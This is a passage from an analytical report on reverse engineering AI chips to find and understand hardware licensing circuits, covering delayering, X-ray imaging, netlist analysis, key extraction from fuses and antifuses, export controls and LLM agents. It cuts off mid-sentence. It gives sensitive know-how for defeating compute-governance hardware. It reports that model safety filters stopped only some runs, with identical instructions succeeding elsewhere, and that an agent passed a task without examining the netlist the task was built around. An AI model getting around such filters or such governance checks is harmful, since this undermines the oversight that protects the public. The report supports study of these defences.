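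Karadağ and colleagues suggest that research has been slow to reach newer nodes partly because nobody has established error-free methods even for the older ones. If "routine" means putting a 28 nm chip in at one end and getting a correct netlist out at the other, then the published evidence is against it. If it means that a good laboratory can get a correct netlist of a chosen block after enough checking and correction, the evidence is compatible with the claim. (Researchers have also compared finished chips from 90 to 28 nm with their original layouts, but that is an easier task, because the layout shows what should be there.)

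A newcomer also can't simply download a working system. Karadağ and colleagues looked for software, images and other materials that would let someone else repeat the published work:

- 31 of the 187 papers claimed to provide such materials. Two papers shared one set, which left 30 sets, of which 24 were fully available and one was partly available.
- 20 of the available sets contained software tools. All 20 ran in the end, but only six ran without problems.
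- 18 papers had both a testable result and the tools to test it. The reviewers reproduced at least some key results for seven of them.

Only seven of the 187 attempts (4%) succeeded. In most of the failed attempts, the reviewers lacked something needed for the test, such as the original chip images, so the other 96% are not necessarily wrong. The reviewers also spent only about six hours on each set and didn't ask the original researchers for help. Among the papers they could properly test, seven of 18 (39%) succeeded. The low overall figure mostly reflects how much of this field's knowledge stays inside the group that produced it, and a new laboratory would have to rebuild a good deal of that knowledge.

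The review also doesn't show what firms and governments do in private. It covers peer-reviewed papers in English and leaves out technical reports, dissertations and papers the reviewers couldn't access. James's account of work on chips well below 28 nm suggests that industry is some way ahead of the academic literature. So the fact that the review found only four papers at 22 nm or below is weak evidence that newer chips are safe from a specialist firm, and even weaker evidence that they are safe from a state.

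### Delayering a whole 10 nm chip

The most ambitious public work below 28 nm is RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics), a programme that aimed to analyse 10 nm chips in full. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded it.

An ion beam normally removes copper and insulation at different speeds, which leaves an uneven surface. The RAVEN engineers added water vapour to even out the speeds. They worked from the back of the die and swept the beam across the entire chip. Metal and insulation give off different ultraviolet light under the beam, so the engineers could tell which material they had reached and when to stop. They imaged the chip with an SEM that has many electron beams and covers a large area much faster than a single beam can.

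The engineers kept the surface flat to within nanometres over the full chip. Their images showed individual vias in the memory, and they could align each layer with the next. This is an advance on delayering a small region, and a laboratory with the same tools could probably delayer a whole 28 nm die, which has thicker layers and coarser wires.

The 10 nm chip was harder to read. The microscope was close to its limit. On one metal layer the wires were intact, but their brightness varied so much along their length that conventional software could hardly have traced them. Neural networks looked much more promising in first attempts. Some capacitors in the logic area also wore away more slowly than their surroundings, so pieces of the layer above remained on top of them. One of the main published images covers 64 by 50 micrometres, about the area one of Petrie's blocks would occupy at 28 nm.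 No complete netlist from the programme has become public.

### Imaging with X-rays

X-ray imaging could make delayering unnecessary. In the sharpest method, ptychography, a narrow X-ray beam moves across the chip in overlapping steps while a detector records how the chip scatters it. Software then reconstructs the image from the scattering patterns, without an image-forming lens. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional view of the wiring. For flat objects such as chips, researchers use a variant called laminography, in which they tilt the axis of rotation.

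*Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) notes that Holler and colleagues used laminography to image chips made on a 16 nm process at a resolution of 18.9 nm. That is fine enough to separate the wires on a 28 nm chip. The 2023 paper itself presents a neural network that reconstructs the chip's interior from fewer measurements, cutting the total time by a factor of up to 9.57. One of its measures of quality is the share of wrongly reconstructed points, which has the same weakness as pixel accuracy.

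The bigger obstacle is access to the particle accelerator, usually a synchrotron the size of a large building. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) describes plans for a tabletop alternative. An SEM's electron beam strikes a metal target next to the chip and produces X-rays, and very sensitive detectors measure how many pass through the chip. If an instrument like this becomes fast and sharp enough, it would be most useful to an inspector who has only one suspicious chip and wants it to still work afterward.

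### Firms, states and universities

Equipment separates these groups more than anything else. Modern tools are often too expensive for universities, and work on advanced nodes also requires a cleanroom. Agencies like to keep their capabilities secret, but Karadağ and colleagues infer from the high cost of sample preparation and imaging that states probably have the best ones. RAVEN supports this inference to some extent, because a government paid for a purpose-built delayering system that few firms or universities could have justified. It also shows that a state can pay companies to build the tools.

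Specialist firms probably have the most practice. A state laboratory might take apart a few important chips a year, while a commercial one has a steady flow of orders and staff who do little else. TechInsights says it has worked with patent owners for over 30 years, and it has written its own software for extracting circuits from images. Experience matters because much of the work depends on the operator's judgement. Karadağ and colleagues note that the field lacks a broad supply of trained people, so a firm or state starting from nothing may find it harder to hire a skilled microscope operator than to buy the microscope.

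Universities are weaker on both counts. Images of real chips are so hard to get that many academic groups train their software on synthetic images, and nobody has properly studied how much this distorts the results. But publishing tools such as SAMSEM, as universities do, lowers the cost for everyone else.

Samples of chips on open sale are rarely hard to get. TechInsights keeps a large stock of devices that goes back to the 1980s. Samples are harder to get if a maker sells an AI chip only to approved customers, or keeps the hardware and only rents out computing time. A state could still try to get a few through a front company. Governance circuits are mainly meant to stop owners who want to run chips without permission, and these owners already have plenty of samples. They may have no laboratory, but might be able to hire one.

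### What the law allows

US law protects the layout of a chip, which it calls a "mask work", against copying, but makes an exception for reverse engineering. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitation on exclusive rights* (2023), anyone may reproduce a layout solely to teach, analyse or evaluate the techniques in it or the organization of its circuitry. They may also use what they learn in their own original layouts. Congress left borderline cases to the courts, as it does with fair use in copyright.

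The exception applies only to rights in the layout. It does not cancel a contract in which the buyer agreed not to take the chip apart. Permission to study the layout of a licence circuit also doesn't settle whether disabling the circuit is legal.

In September 2024, the US government announced new export controls in the Federal Register on certain scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips and on software that extracts layouts. According to *Qualms About Quantum*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the microscopes were included because they can be used to reverse engineer chips. The software controls can apply even inside the United States, where showing the software to a foreign employee may count as an export if that person comes from one of a group of countries that includes China.

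The EU (2025) has similar entries in its list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The microscope entry covers only SEMs with all seven listed features, including very precise positioning and images of more than 200 million pixels. The 268-million-pixel images that James describes would meet the last condition. An ordinary laboratory SEM would probably fail several of the others, and the entry exempts microscopes designed to take the standard wafer carriers used in factories. The software entry is broader. It covers programs that extract layouts from SEM images, align the layers, and produce a multi-layer layout or a netlist, whatever the chip's size or node. A newer EU list took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master*, a trade software company's summary of the main changes, mentions neither entry, so both have probably carried over.

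Exporting anything on the EU list requires a licence, and Karadağ and colleagues warn that this may apply even to open-source tools for chip reverse engineering. They want governments to reconsider the rules, which they say hold back public research and concentrate the skill among a privileged few. The rules may well slow a company or state that needs to import the best microscopes. They have much less effect on one that already has them, and reverse engineering a 28 nm chip doesn't require the best microscopes.

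## Finding and understanding the governance circuit in the netlist

A netlist is enough to copy or simulate a circuit, but it doesn't show what the circuit is for. Synthesis software, which turns the designer's code into gates, discards names, module boundaries and the grouping of bits into numbers. A line such as "if the licence is valid, add 1,000 to the allowance" becomes a few hundred gates among millions, and nothing marks them as belonging together.

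Karadağ and colleagues divide recovering this information into four steps: partitioning the netlist into groups of gates, identifying what each group does, recovering the algorithm the groups carry out together, and interpreting that algorithm in context. Analysts rarely follow these steps in order. Hepp and colleagues describe this part of reverse engineering as exploratory and count a partly identified circuit as a result in its own right.

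Wallat, Albartus and colleagues released HAL, a free program for analyzing netlists, in *Highway to HAL* (2019). HAL treats a netlist as a graph, with gates as the nodes and connections as the edges, so analysts can use general methods for finding patterns in graphs. It also displays the circuit and lets analysts write their own scripts. Karadağ and colleagues name it as one of the few shared tools in the field, although even HAL is not widely used.

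### Grouping the gates

Gates in the same module usually have more connections to each other than to the rest of the chip. Clustering software can therefore suggest module boundaries, much as it finds groups of friends in a social network. Position is another clue, because layout software places connected cells close together to keep the wires short. A netlist extracted from chip images includes the position of every cell.

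Other methods look for registers, which are sets of flip-flops that together hold one number. All the bits of a register normally load a new value at the same moment, so they share an enable wire. They also tend to receive data from the same neighbouring registers and send it to the same destinations. DANA, a method included in HAL, groups flip-flops by these shared connections and repeats the process, using the groups from each round to improve the next. A related approach compares the gates that feed each flip-flop, which should look similar for every bit of a number because each bit goes through the same operation.

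Control logic tends to break this pattern. If a flip-flop's input logic differs from its neighbours', or its output switches other registers on and off, it probably helps determine what the circuit does next rather than storing data.

As a small example, suppose that three flip-flops, which the software has labelled f7, f12 and f31, share an enable wire. Whenever that wire is 1, the gates in front of them follow these rules:

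- f12 always flips.
- f31 flips if f12 is 0.
- f7 flips if f12 and f31 are both 0.

The shared wire suggests that this is a three-bit register, and the order of the bits follows from the rules. In ordinary arithmetic, the lowest bit can affect all the others, while the highest bit affects only itself. So f12 is the lowest bit and f7 the highest. Written from highest bit to lowest, the register counts down from 100 to 011 to 010, or from 4 to 3 to 2.

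### Identifying the modules

An analyst can work out what a group of gates does by comparing it with a library of known modules. Exact comparison is slow, and it often fails because synthesis software can build the same adder from many different combinations of gates. Many methods therefore compute a summary of each group's structure and look for the closest summary in the library.

Graph neural networks learn such summaries from examples. Each gate starts with a short description, such as its type and number of connections. The network then updates every gate's description using those of its neighbours. After a few rounds, the description reflects a small region of the circuit, and the network uses it to predict whether the gate belongs to an adder or a multiplier, for example. Researchers train the network on netlists in which they already know what each gate belongs to. Karadağ and colleagues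 point out that some of these methods have been evaluated only on easy cases, such as netlists in which the synthesis software was not allowed to merge logic across modules.

A prediction or a library match is only a guess. Formal equivalence checking can confirm it by showing that no input makes the group of gates and the suspected function give different results. For the three-bit counter, the software would compare the gates with the function "subtract one" on all eight possible values. A 32-bit counter has about 4.3 billion values, but a solver can usually prove that the two match without trying every one.

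The solver has to know the order of the bits, though, so clues like the ones in the counter are very useful. The number of possible orders grows from six for three bits to about 2.6 × 10<sup>35</sup> for 32 bits.

*HAL* (2025), a more recent description of the program, lists tools for several of these jobs. They recover registers, identify additions, subtractions and counters, and pass on known bit orders from one register to the next. The HAWKEYE tool scans a netlist for symmetric ciphers, which use the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt, and tries to identify the cipher from its substitution tables. HAWKEYE would probably miss Petrie's main design because that design uses public-key cryptography, but it might find one of the alternative blocks that store secret keys, if that block used a standard cipher.

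### From modules to an algorithm

A list of modules doesn't show when each one operates. A state machine usually controls this, using a small register to hold the current step and logic to choose the next one. In Petrie's block, the steps might be to issue a nonce, wait for a licence, check it and update the allowance.

The next step depends on the current one, so the state register's output feeds back to its input. Wallat and colleagues find such loops with a standard graph algorithm, then evaluate the logic to list every state the machine can reach. This works for small machines, but the number of possible states doubles with every flip-flop, so 20 flip-flops allow about a million. A 128-bit nonce register has far too many to list, so the analyst must first separate the control logic from the data.

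Separating control logic from data paths can be very difficult, because data often influences the next step and synthesis software mixes the two. Few published methods even try to combine them into one description of the algorithm.

The last step is to work out what the circuit is for. Suppose an analyst has proved that a group of gates checks ECDSA signatures. This alone doesn't show that the circuit enforces a licence, because many chips check signatures at startup to confirm that their firmware is genuine. The analyst also has to trace the circuit's "valid signature" output to the allowance counter, then find the logic that stops working when the counter reaches zero.

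### What Petrie's block would look like

Several parts of the block would leave recognizable traces in a netlist. Each of them also has innocent lookalikes.

| Part of the block | What appears in the netlist | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Ring oscillator | A loop of gates with no flip-flop in it | Temperature sensors, speed monitors, other random number generators |
| Signature check | Arithmetic on very long numbers, with a long sequence of steps | Other cryptography |
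| Public key and curve point | Fixed bits that are the same in every copy | Lookup tables, start-up settings |
| Usage allowance | A register that counts down and goes up only under one condition | Timers, packet counters |
| Connection to essential logic | A test for zero that can block nearby logic | Power-saving circuits |
| Thousands of blocks | A pattern of about 9,000 gates that keeps recurring | Arithmetic units, memory controllers |

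The ring oscillator is probably the easiest part to find because it is a loop with no flip-flop. In ordinary digital logic, every loop passes through a flip-flop, which holds the signal until the next clock tick. Loops without one are rare, and software can list them quickly even in a very large netlist. A few dozen might be sensors, but a thousand similar loops spread across the die would need another explanation.

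ECDSA typically uses numbers of around 256 bits, but these can be hard to spot in the netlist because a compact circuit doesn't need a 256-bit multiplier. It can process the numbers in short pieces, reusing one small arithmetic unit. Some elliptic curves also use arithmetic without carries, which a tool that looks for carry chains would miss. The analyst might instead notice an arithmetic unit that seems far too small for the amount of storage and the number of steps around it.

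The hardwired public key may not appear as a row of ones and zeros, because synthesis software simplifies any gate that has a constant input. For example, a NAND gate with one input fixed at 1 becomes an inverter. But if the circuit reads the key in pieces, the bits will probably remain together as a small lookup table, and the analyst can recover them by simulating a read of each position. The table may also contain the point *G*, which is published for the standard curves. If 256 bits match the published point for one of these curves, the circuit almost certainly uses that curve, since the chance of a random match is about 1 in 10<sup>77</sup>.

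Repetition alone doesn't identify the governance circuit, because AI chips also repeat ordinary circuits many times. Google's first TPU, for example, had 65,536 identical multipliers. But a multiplier contains neither a ring oscillator nor a long constant, so a repeated pattern with both would stand out. An analyst who knows roughly what to look for and has a netlist covering a few copies of the circuit could probably locate it without understanding most of the netlist.

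### What would hide it

Synthesis software often merges logic across module boundaries to save space. Petrie wants each security block mixed in with the essential logic it controls, which could encourage this merging. The block and that logic may then share gates, so the analyst may not be able to tell exactly where the block ends. If the copies of the block control different logic, the software may also merge each one differently, so their netlists may not be identical. Layout software can also place and wire each copy differently, so the copies may not look alike in the images.

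Ordinary synthesis rearranges the gates between flip-flops but mostly leaves the flip-flops alone, so it is less likely to disguise them by accident. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HWRE-Bench* by running a netlist of about 2,000 cells through three rounds of randomized synthesis. Nearly all the register bits could still be matched one to one with signals in the original design. An analyst could therefore compare two suspected copies by how the flip-flops within each influence one another, and ignore the exact gates. However, the test circuit was small, and a designer who wanted to hide the copies could change the flip-flops as well.

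### A controller chip in the iPhone 7

Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023) give the best public account of the whole process, from netlist to explanation, in *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*. They analysed a small iPhone 7 FPGA that Apple calls Maggie. They didn't have to photograph the chip, because an FPGA gets its circuit from a configuration file, and Apple ships Maggie's file unencrypted with the phone's software. They converted this file into a netlist of 5,046 elements, including 1,342 flip-flops. Maggie is probably a larger circuit than Petrie's block, since one FPGA lookup table can replace several ordinary gates.

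Maggie controls the motor that makes the home button feel as if it clicks. Klix and colleagues already had a good idea of this from patents, firmware and leaked circuit board plans, but they wanted to recover the exact algorithm.

They began by cleaning up the netlist and grouping the gates, partly with software and partly by hand. They assigned 83% of the gates to some structure and found the bit order for about 71% of the signal groups that needed one. The automatic methods failed on the control logic. The usual search for feedback loops returned a single loop of more than 5,000 gates, nearly the whole circuit.

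So Klix and colleagues stopped trying to untangle the control logic and observed it in operation instead. They built a small adapter board that sat between Maggie and the phone's circuit board and recorded every signal going in and out. Then they fed the recorded inputs into a simulation of the netlist and looked at which parts were active at each moment. Four multiplier units did almost all the calculations. The team traced where each unit's inputs came from, step by step, and used this to write a Python program that computed the same results as the chip.

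At that point they had the algorithm but couldn't fully explain it, so they gave the program to a signal processing expert, who didn't need to know anything about the netlist. The final explanation covered the filters, their exact settings, and the feedback loop that keeps the motor on its intended path.

The analysis took months, mainly because of the time spent building tools. Klix and colleagues later automated much of the work. Extracting Maggie's algorithm had taken them several weeks by hand but took days with the new tools. They also tested the tools on a signal-processing circuit of 1,044 gates whose design was public. The software assigned more than 95% of the gates automatically, and the whole analysis took a few days.

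These times may be too optimistic for a licence circuit, because the tools work best on signal processing, which is mostly regular arithmetic. Across the test circuits, they proved that an average of 32% of the ordinary logic gates belonged to arithmetic operations, with a range of 1% to 91%. For SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, the figure was 10% on one make of FPGA and 27% on another.

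Recorded signals also have the same gap as Tekmos' emulator tests, because a chip in normal use receives only valid licences. The analyst would have to try invalid licences in the simulation, and might still overlook some unusual cases.

### How people solve these problems

*Hardware Reverse Engineering* argues that an analyst with enough resources will always succeed, so the useful question is how long it takes and how much it costs. It also notes that nobody had found a way to measure the human effort.

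Experiments since then have been small. In *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2021), eight participants and one outside expert used HAL to find and remove a hidden ownership mark in a netlist. The expert took 162 minutes and the fastest participant took 169. Both broke the problem into smaller parts, and the expert rarely got stuck. The similar times are mildly encouraging for training new analysts, but one expert is too few to show how much experience helps.

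Other researchers have tried to make such experiments easier to run. *REVERSIM* (2023) presents a game in which players work out small circuits. It notes earlier signs that working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once, may help people solve these problems quickly. In *I see an IC* (2024), Walendy, Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 41 people playing the game and had them explain their thinking, either as they worked or afterwards. The eye tracking showed which gates people were looking at, and the explanations helped to show why.

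This was mainly a test of the research method, and the puzzles had only three switches, so there were only eight possible answers. Neither experiment can be used to predict how long a team would need for a 9,000-gate block. The Maggie case is more informative, even though it involved only one team and one chip.

### Language models and AI agents

AI may soon make these human estimates obsolete. Several papers from November 2026 report tests of language models that can run programs, examine the results and try again.

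Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, present a system called LOCA, which turns a netlist back into the kind of code that engineers write. It works in four stages:

1. Ordinary software groups related flip-flops and finds all the logic that determines each group's next value.
2. Separate AI agents each receive one of these pieces and rewrite it as compact code.
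3. A formal checker proves that the new code matches the gates, or gives the agent an example where it fails. If the agent can't fix the code, the original gates stay in place.
4. More agents combine and simplify the pieces, and the checker tests every change.

Efe and colleagues counted a result as a success if the code was provably equivalent to the netlist and eliminated more than 60% of its basic logic operations. They tested 21 pairings of an AI model with a circuit. LOCA succeeded at least once on 17 of them, while giving a model the whole netlist at once succeeded on six. With the cheapest model, a typical run cost less than a dollar.

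Success depended heavily on how the netlist was divided. Efe and colleagues tried four other ways, and none worked. So the older methods for grouping flip-flops still matter, even when an AI model does the rewriting.

The largest circuit LOCA recovered was a 4,909-gate serial interface, in one of four runs. An earlier version recovered a simplified Intel 80386 processor of 20,794 gates in one of two runs. Petrie's block falls between the two in size. But all three runs on a 3,375-gate circuit for DES, an old encryption standard, failed. This suggests that size is a poor guide to difficulty, though it doesn't show that LOCA would fail on Petrie's block, because elliptic-curve arithmetic is quite different from DES. LOCA also requires a circuit that runs on a single clock, so someone would have to remove the ring oscillator first.

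Arithmetic may be less of a problem. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model specialized tools and tested it on 30 netlists from a 2022 contest. It recovered readable arithmetic from all 30 and proved every result correct. Two earlier methods without language models succeeded on 23 and 26.

On one of these netlists, for example, the automatic tools failed and the model's first attempt was wrong. The model then tested sums of two inputs near a suspicious boundary. A sum of 511 behaved normally, but a sum of 512 acted like −512. The circuit was therefore storing the sum as a signed ten-bit number, and correcting this fixed the code.

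None of the 30 circuits had flip-flops, so each did its calculation in one step. A similar system might identify the small arithmetic unit in Petrie's block, but it would need another method to recover the long sequence of steps that checks a signature.

Zhou and colleagues tried to measure understanding more directly. In one task, an agent received a specification and a netlist of 2,072 cells with eight planted faults. It had to write tests that would expose each of these faults and some hidden ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol passed in three of five valid runs, and a typical run took 25 minutes. When it received the chip's layout instead, it wrote its own program to extract the netlist and passed in two of four runs, typically in 37 minutes. The layout was a clean design file, so the agent didn't have to deal with dust, damaged wires or blurred images.

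The agent could sometimes pass without understanding the netlist. After Zhou and colleagues shortened and changed the instructions, the share of the agent's actions spent examining the netlist's structure fell from 33% to 2%, while the pass rate stayed about the same. The agent had started to build a model from the specification and compare the model's behaviour with the circuit's. An inspector with the original specification could use this shortcut, but an attacker who has only the chip could not.

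Of 29 failed runs on this task, 26 missed at least one hidden fault. These faults appeared only in rare situations that random testing seldom reaches. A weakness in a licence circuit could easily be of this kind, so an agent might correctly explain how the circuit normally works and still miss its most important flaw.

Two other tests had no complete specification to lean on:

- An agent had to write a driver, the software that operates a piece of hardware, for an undocumented data-transfer circuit. There were only two valid runs. One passed all 30 tests in 14 minutes, while the other passed 12 after 71 minutes.
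- Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received only the layout of a small AI circuit with about 1,900 gates. In under ten minutes, it identified the main operations and wrote code that matched the circuit over more than 250,000 clock cycles.

Safety filters did little to prevent this work. They stopped 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 44 runs on the fault-finding task and its variants, but other runs with the same instructions went ahead.

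Having the netlist probably helps a great deal. *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rebuild 18 circuits, of 3,700 to 648,000 cells, by sending signals to their pins and watching the responses. Only 102 of 648 attempts (15.7%) passed every test. The share of perfect results was the same when the agents were told what the circuit was for and what each pin did. Most of these circuits were much larger than the ones in the netlist experiments, so the results are not directly comparable. A licence circuit should be especially hard to study this way, because an outsider without valid licences would see it produce random numbers and reject everything it received.

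### Working with an imperfect netlist

Karadağ and colleagues found that almost all published netlist analysis methods assume an error-free netlist. The AI experiments also began with clean design files. A netlist from a real chip would have perhaps 300 to 2,500 wiring errors in a block of 9,000 gates. Maggie's netlist, which didn't come from images, had 36 incomplete connections.

A few wrong connections in the netlist may not change the results of clustering and register grouping, because these methods rely on many connections at once. Formal checks are much more sensitive to errors. LOCA, for instance, proves that its code matches the netlist, so if the netlist is wrong, LOCA will produce readable code that provably matches the wrong circuit.

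But a failed check can also help find the error. Suppose the software misread a gate in the three-bit counter, so that f7 seems to flip whenever f31 is 0, whatever the value of f12. The checker would report that 5 is followed by 0 instead of 4. Only f7 would have the wrong value, so the analyst would know which part of the image to recheck. Klix and colleagues repaired Maggie's 36 broken connections in a similar way, once they understood the surrounding circuitry. Claude Opus 5.5 also found wires with no source in its netlist, traced the problem to a metal layer it had left out, and corrected its program.

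The signature check is harder to repair but easy to test. An analyst can simulate it with a nonce and a licence that the real chip accepted. One wrong wire in the arithmetic will almost certainly make the simulation reject the licence, so if the simulation accepts it, that part of the netlist is very probably correct. A rejection gives hardly any clue where the error is, because each step of the calculation scrambles the result of the one before. To find the error, the analyst would have to check the smaller modules one at a time or compare several copies of the block.

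## What the layout does not show: firmware, fuses and keys

An analyst can recover a perfect netlist of a governance circuit and still not know its keys, how many licences it has accepted, or which program decides whether a licence is valid. A netlist describes what all chips of one design share. The factory prints each layer through a mask, a stencil it reuses for every chip, so every chip gets the same transistors, wires and vias. The manufacturer or the owner writes data into each chip later, usually without changing the wiring.

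Some of a governance circuit's data can come from the mask, such as the authority's public key, which can be the same on every chip. A chip's identity number and private attestation key have to differ from chip to chip, so they need another kind of storage. So does a permanent record of used licences, because it has to change during the chip's life.

| Where the data is | Do ordinary layer images show it? | Can another examination show it? | Public evidence |
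|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired constants | Yes, as part of the logic | Not needed | Strong |
| Mask ROM | Yes | Not needed | Strong |
| Electrical fuses | Usually | Rarely needed | Strong |
| Antifuses | No | Yes, by imaging electrical differences | One 40 nm chip, with a partial readout |
| Flash memory | No | Yes, on older chips | Good at 250 nm, uncertain at 28 nm |
| Battery-backed memory | No | Sometimes, while the chip has power | A 20 nm chip with unusually large cells |
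| Physical unclonable functions | No | Sometimes, while the chip has power | A 180 nm chip |

### Constants, ROM and fuses

An analyst recovers hardwired constants, such as the public key in Petrie's security blocks, along with the rest of the logic. Mask ROM is read-only memory that often holds the first program a chip runs at start-up. Its contents are also part of the layout, with each bit stored as a small difference in shape, such as a via that is present or missing.

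Hobbyists routinely use free software to read mask ROMs from old game hardware, according to *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025). MITRE's *CWE-1278*, an entry in a public catalogue of design weaknesses, uses a secret key stored in ROM as its example of what not to do. A public key can be stored in mask ROM because it doesn't need to be secret.

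A fuse starts as a conducting link, and programming breaks it. On some older chips, a laser cuts fuses in the top metal layer at the factory, and the cuts are visible under a light microscope without removing any layers. Electrical fuses blow when a large current passes through them. In a metal fuse, this leaves a gap that is visible in an SEM. In a polysilicon fuse, the current pushes aside a metal-rich coating, and the bare patch stands out in a backscattered-electron image.

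Fuses are easy to read, but their values apply only to the chip being examined. Another chip from the same wafer will have a different identity number and perhaps a different licence count.

### Antifuses and the RP2350

Unlike a fuse, an antifuse starts as an insulator, and a high voltage punches a conducting path through it. Modern antifuses use the insulation under a transistor's gate, which can be as thin as 1 nm. The damage is too small for an SEM to show.

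A transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through a very thin slice of the chip, can image it. But one laboratory quoted Zonenberg and colleagues over $3,000 per slice, and they estimate that reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars. For years, suppliers advertised antifuses as practically unreadable. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chip designs, called them promising for storing keys, partly because they are hard to locate with an SEM. Zonenberg and colleagues also know of a security testing firm that assumed attackers could read flash, ROM and fuses but not antifuses.

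In January 2025, researchers showed that imaging can expose data stored in antifuse memory. Their target was the RP2350, a cheap 40 nm microcontroller from Raspberry Pi that keeps its keys in a widely used antifuse memory made by Synopsys. Programming an antifuse damages it physically, and the researchers imaged the electrical effect of that damage. A programmed antifuse conducts and an unprogrammed one doesn't, and an ion-beam microscope can make this difference visible. Engineers already used the technique to find out why chips fail.

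After the team had practiced on blank chips, reading the memory took about a day of preparation and a few hours on the microscope. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), a report from IOActive, the security company where the team works, cites a university that charges $365 an hour for such a microscope and an operator, so five hours would cost about $1,800. One target chip can be enough, but IOActive expects a real attacker to get several in case one breaks.

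The readout combines two neighbouring rows of memory, so for each pair of bits it shows only whether at least one is a 1. If one row is blank, a secret in the other can be read completely. But if a random 256-bit key fills both rows, about 96 of its 128 pairs will show a 1, and each of those could be 01, 10 or 11. That leaves 3<sup>96</sup> possible keys, or about 6 × 10<sup>45</sup>, far too many to try. Zonenberg and colleagues identified several ways that might separate the rows, but did not demonstrate them.

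Raspberry Pi had offered a prize for extracting a secret from the chip. Its *Security through transparency* says that IOActive "(almost)" demonstrated the readout. The company paid IOActive and three other winners the full $20,000 each. It recommended storing every secret bit as either 01 or 10, since the two look the same to this method. In case someone learns to tell them apart, it suggested spreading each secret over a larger block of such pairs and computing the key from the whole block.

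*Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) reports that a later revision of the chip has a start-up program that better resists deliberately caused errors, and a fix for a separate power problem in the antifuse memory. Neither change would stop someone from imaging the antifuses.

When Raspberry Pi announced the results, IOActive had not tried the method on other antifuse designs or process nodes, but expected it to work on many of them. A designer at 28 nm should probably assume that a good laboratory can read antifuses, even though this has been publicly demonstrated on only one memory.

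### Flash, battery-backed memory and unclonable functions

Flash memory stores each bit as electric charge trapped in an insulated piece of silicon, so ordinary layer images show rows of identical cells, whatever the data. *Experimental Investigation of Programmed State Stability in OxRAM Resistive Memories* (2018) puts this charge at about 200 electrons per cell at 20 nm, of which the cell can tolerate losing about 20. *Defense-in-Depth* warns that imaging a cell can disturb or erase the charge.

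Researchers have read flash with an SEM on older chips. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) describes recovering the firmware of a 250 nm chip from 96 images. The researchers got the error rate below 0.005% and ended up with an error-free file. At that rate, a 256-bit key would come out perfect about 99% of the time. *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026) reports reading crash data from a badly damaged airbag controller's EEPROM, a close relative of flash. These results don't show that the same can be done at 28 nm, where the cells are much smaller and hold less charge.

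Flash memory is often on a separate chip, because adding it to a logic chip takes many extra manufacturing steps. An attacker can unsolder the flash chip and read it electrically, without a microscope. Manufacturers therefore often encrypt the flash chip's contents and keep the decryption key in fuses or antifuses on the main chip.

Battery-backed memory loses its data when the power goes off, so an analyst who delayers the chip finds no data there. The chip can also erase the data if it detects tampering. However, *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* (2020) notes that researchers have used a laser to read such a memory while it had power. That memory was in a 20 nm FPGA, but its cells were about ten times larger than expected for that process, and normal-sized cells would be harder to read. Battery-backed memory also has a practical drawback,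 since the battery must last through shipping and storage.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from small random differences between chips, such as whether each memory cell tends to start up as a 0 or a 1, so the chip doesn't have to store the key. Layer images don't show these tendencies. Researchers have measured them with a laser on a working 180 nm microcontroller, but that is weak evidence that the same method would work on a 28 nm chip. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss PUFs that derive the key from the electrical properties of a protective enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those properties, so the chip can no longer produce the key. A PUF based on memory cells doesn't protect the rest of the chip in this way.

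Reading a stored key can be much easier than understanding the circuit around it. Hepp and colleagues used interviews with specialists to score the severity of six attacks that involve reverse engineering. Reading keys from unprotected permanent memory scored highest, at 7.36 out of 10, and the next highest attack scored 4.42. The attacker needs images of the memory but no netlist. Hepp and colleagues list antifuses as one possible defence, but that defence looks less convincing after the RP2350 result.

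### Shared secrets and class breaks

A class break is a discovery on one chip that defeats the security of every chip of the same design. Class breaks are very likely when all the chips share the same secrets.

Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips, and reading the secret in one of them takes two working days and $3,000. If all the chips share the secret, the owner pays $3,000, or 30 cents per chip, and finishes in two days. If every chip has its own secret, the job costs $30 million and takes 20,000 working days, or about a year for 80 laboratories. This is why Petrie recommends that any secrets in a security block be unique to each chip, and prefers a public-key design that stores no secrets.

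Unique secrets also limit what an attacker gains by removing a chip's wiring to read its memory, since this destroys the chip. Some of Petrie's alternative blocks store a secret key that an attacker could use to forge licences. If the key works only for the destroyed chip, the forged licences are useless.

Attestation is different because a private key is still useful after its chip is destroyed. An attacker could load the key into other hardware and sign false statements as the original chip. O'Gara and colleagues worry about an owner who copies the key, moves the chip to a forbidden country and uses the copy to answer location checks from the original location. To do this, the owner has to extract the key and leave the chip working.

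The other three winning attacks on the RP2350 are more worrying here than the antifuse imaging. They disturbed the chip while it was running, through its power supply or with a laser, and did not require taking its memory apart. If each chip has its own secrets, the owner would still have to repeat the attack on every chip, but $3,000 per chip might be worth paying if the chips are expensive accelerators.

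Some class breaks don't involve a secret. A mistake in the licence-checking logic is present in every chip made with the same masks, and the manufacturer can't fix it in chips it has already sold. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the chip design to limit the damage. If a manufacturer sold equal numbers of four different designs, a flaw in only one of them would affect a quarter of the chips.

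### Licensing in firmware

Licensing doesn't necessarily need a new circuit. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposed adding it to existing AI chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip, has its own number and permits a certain number of clock cycles. The scheme works like this:

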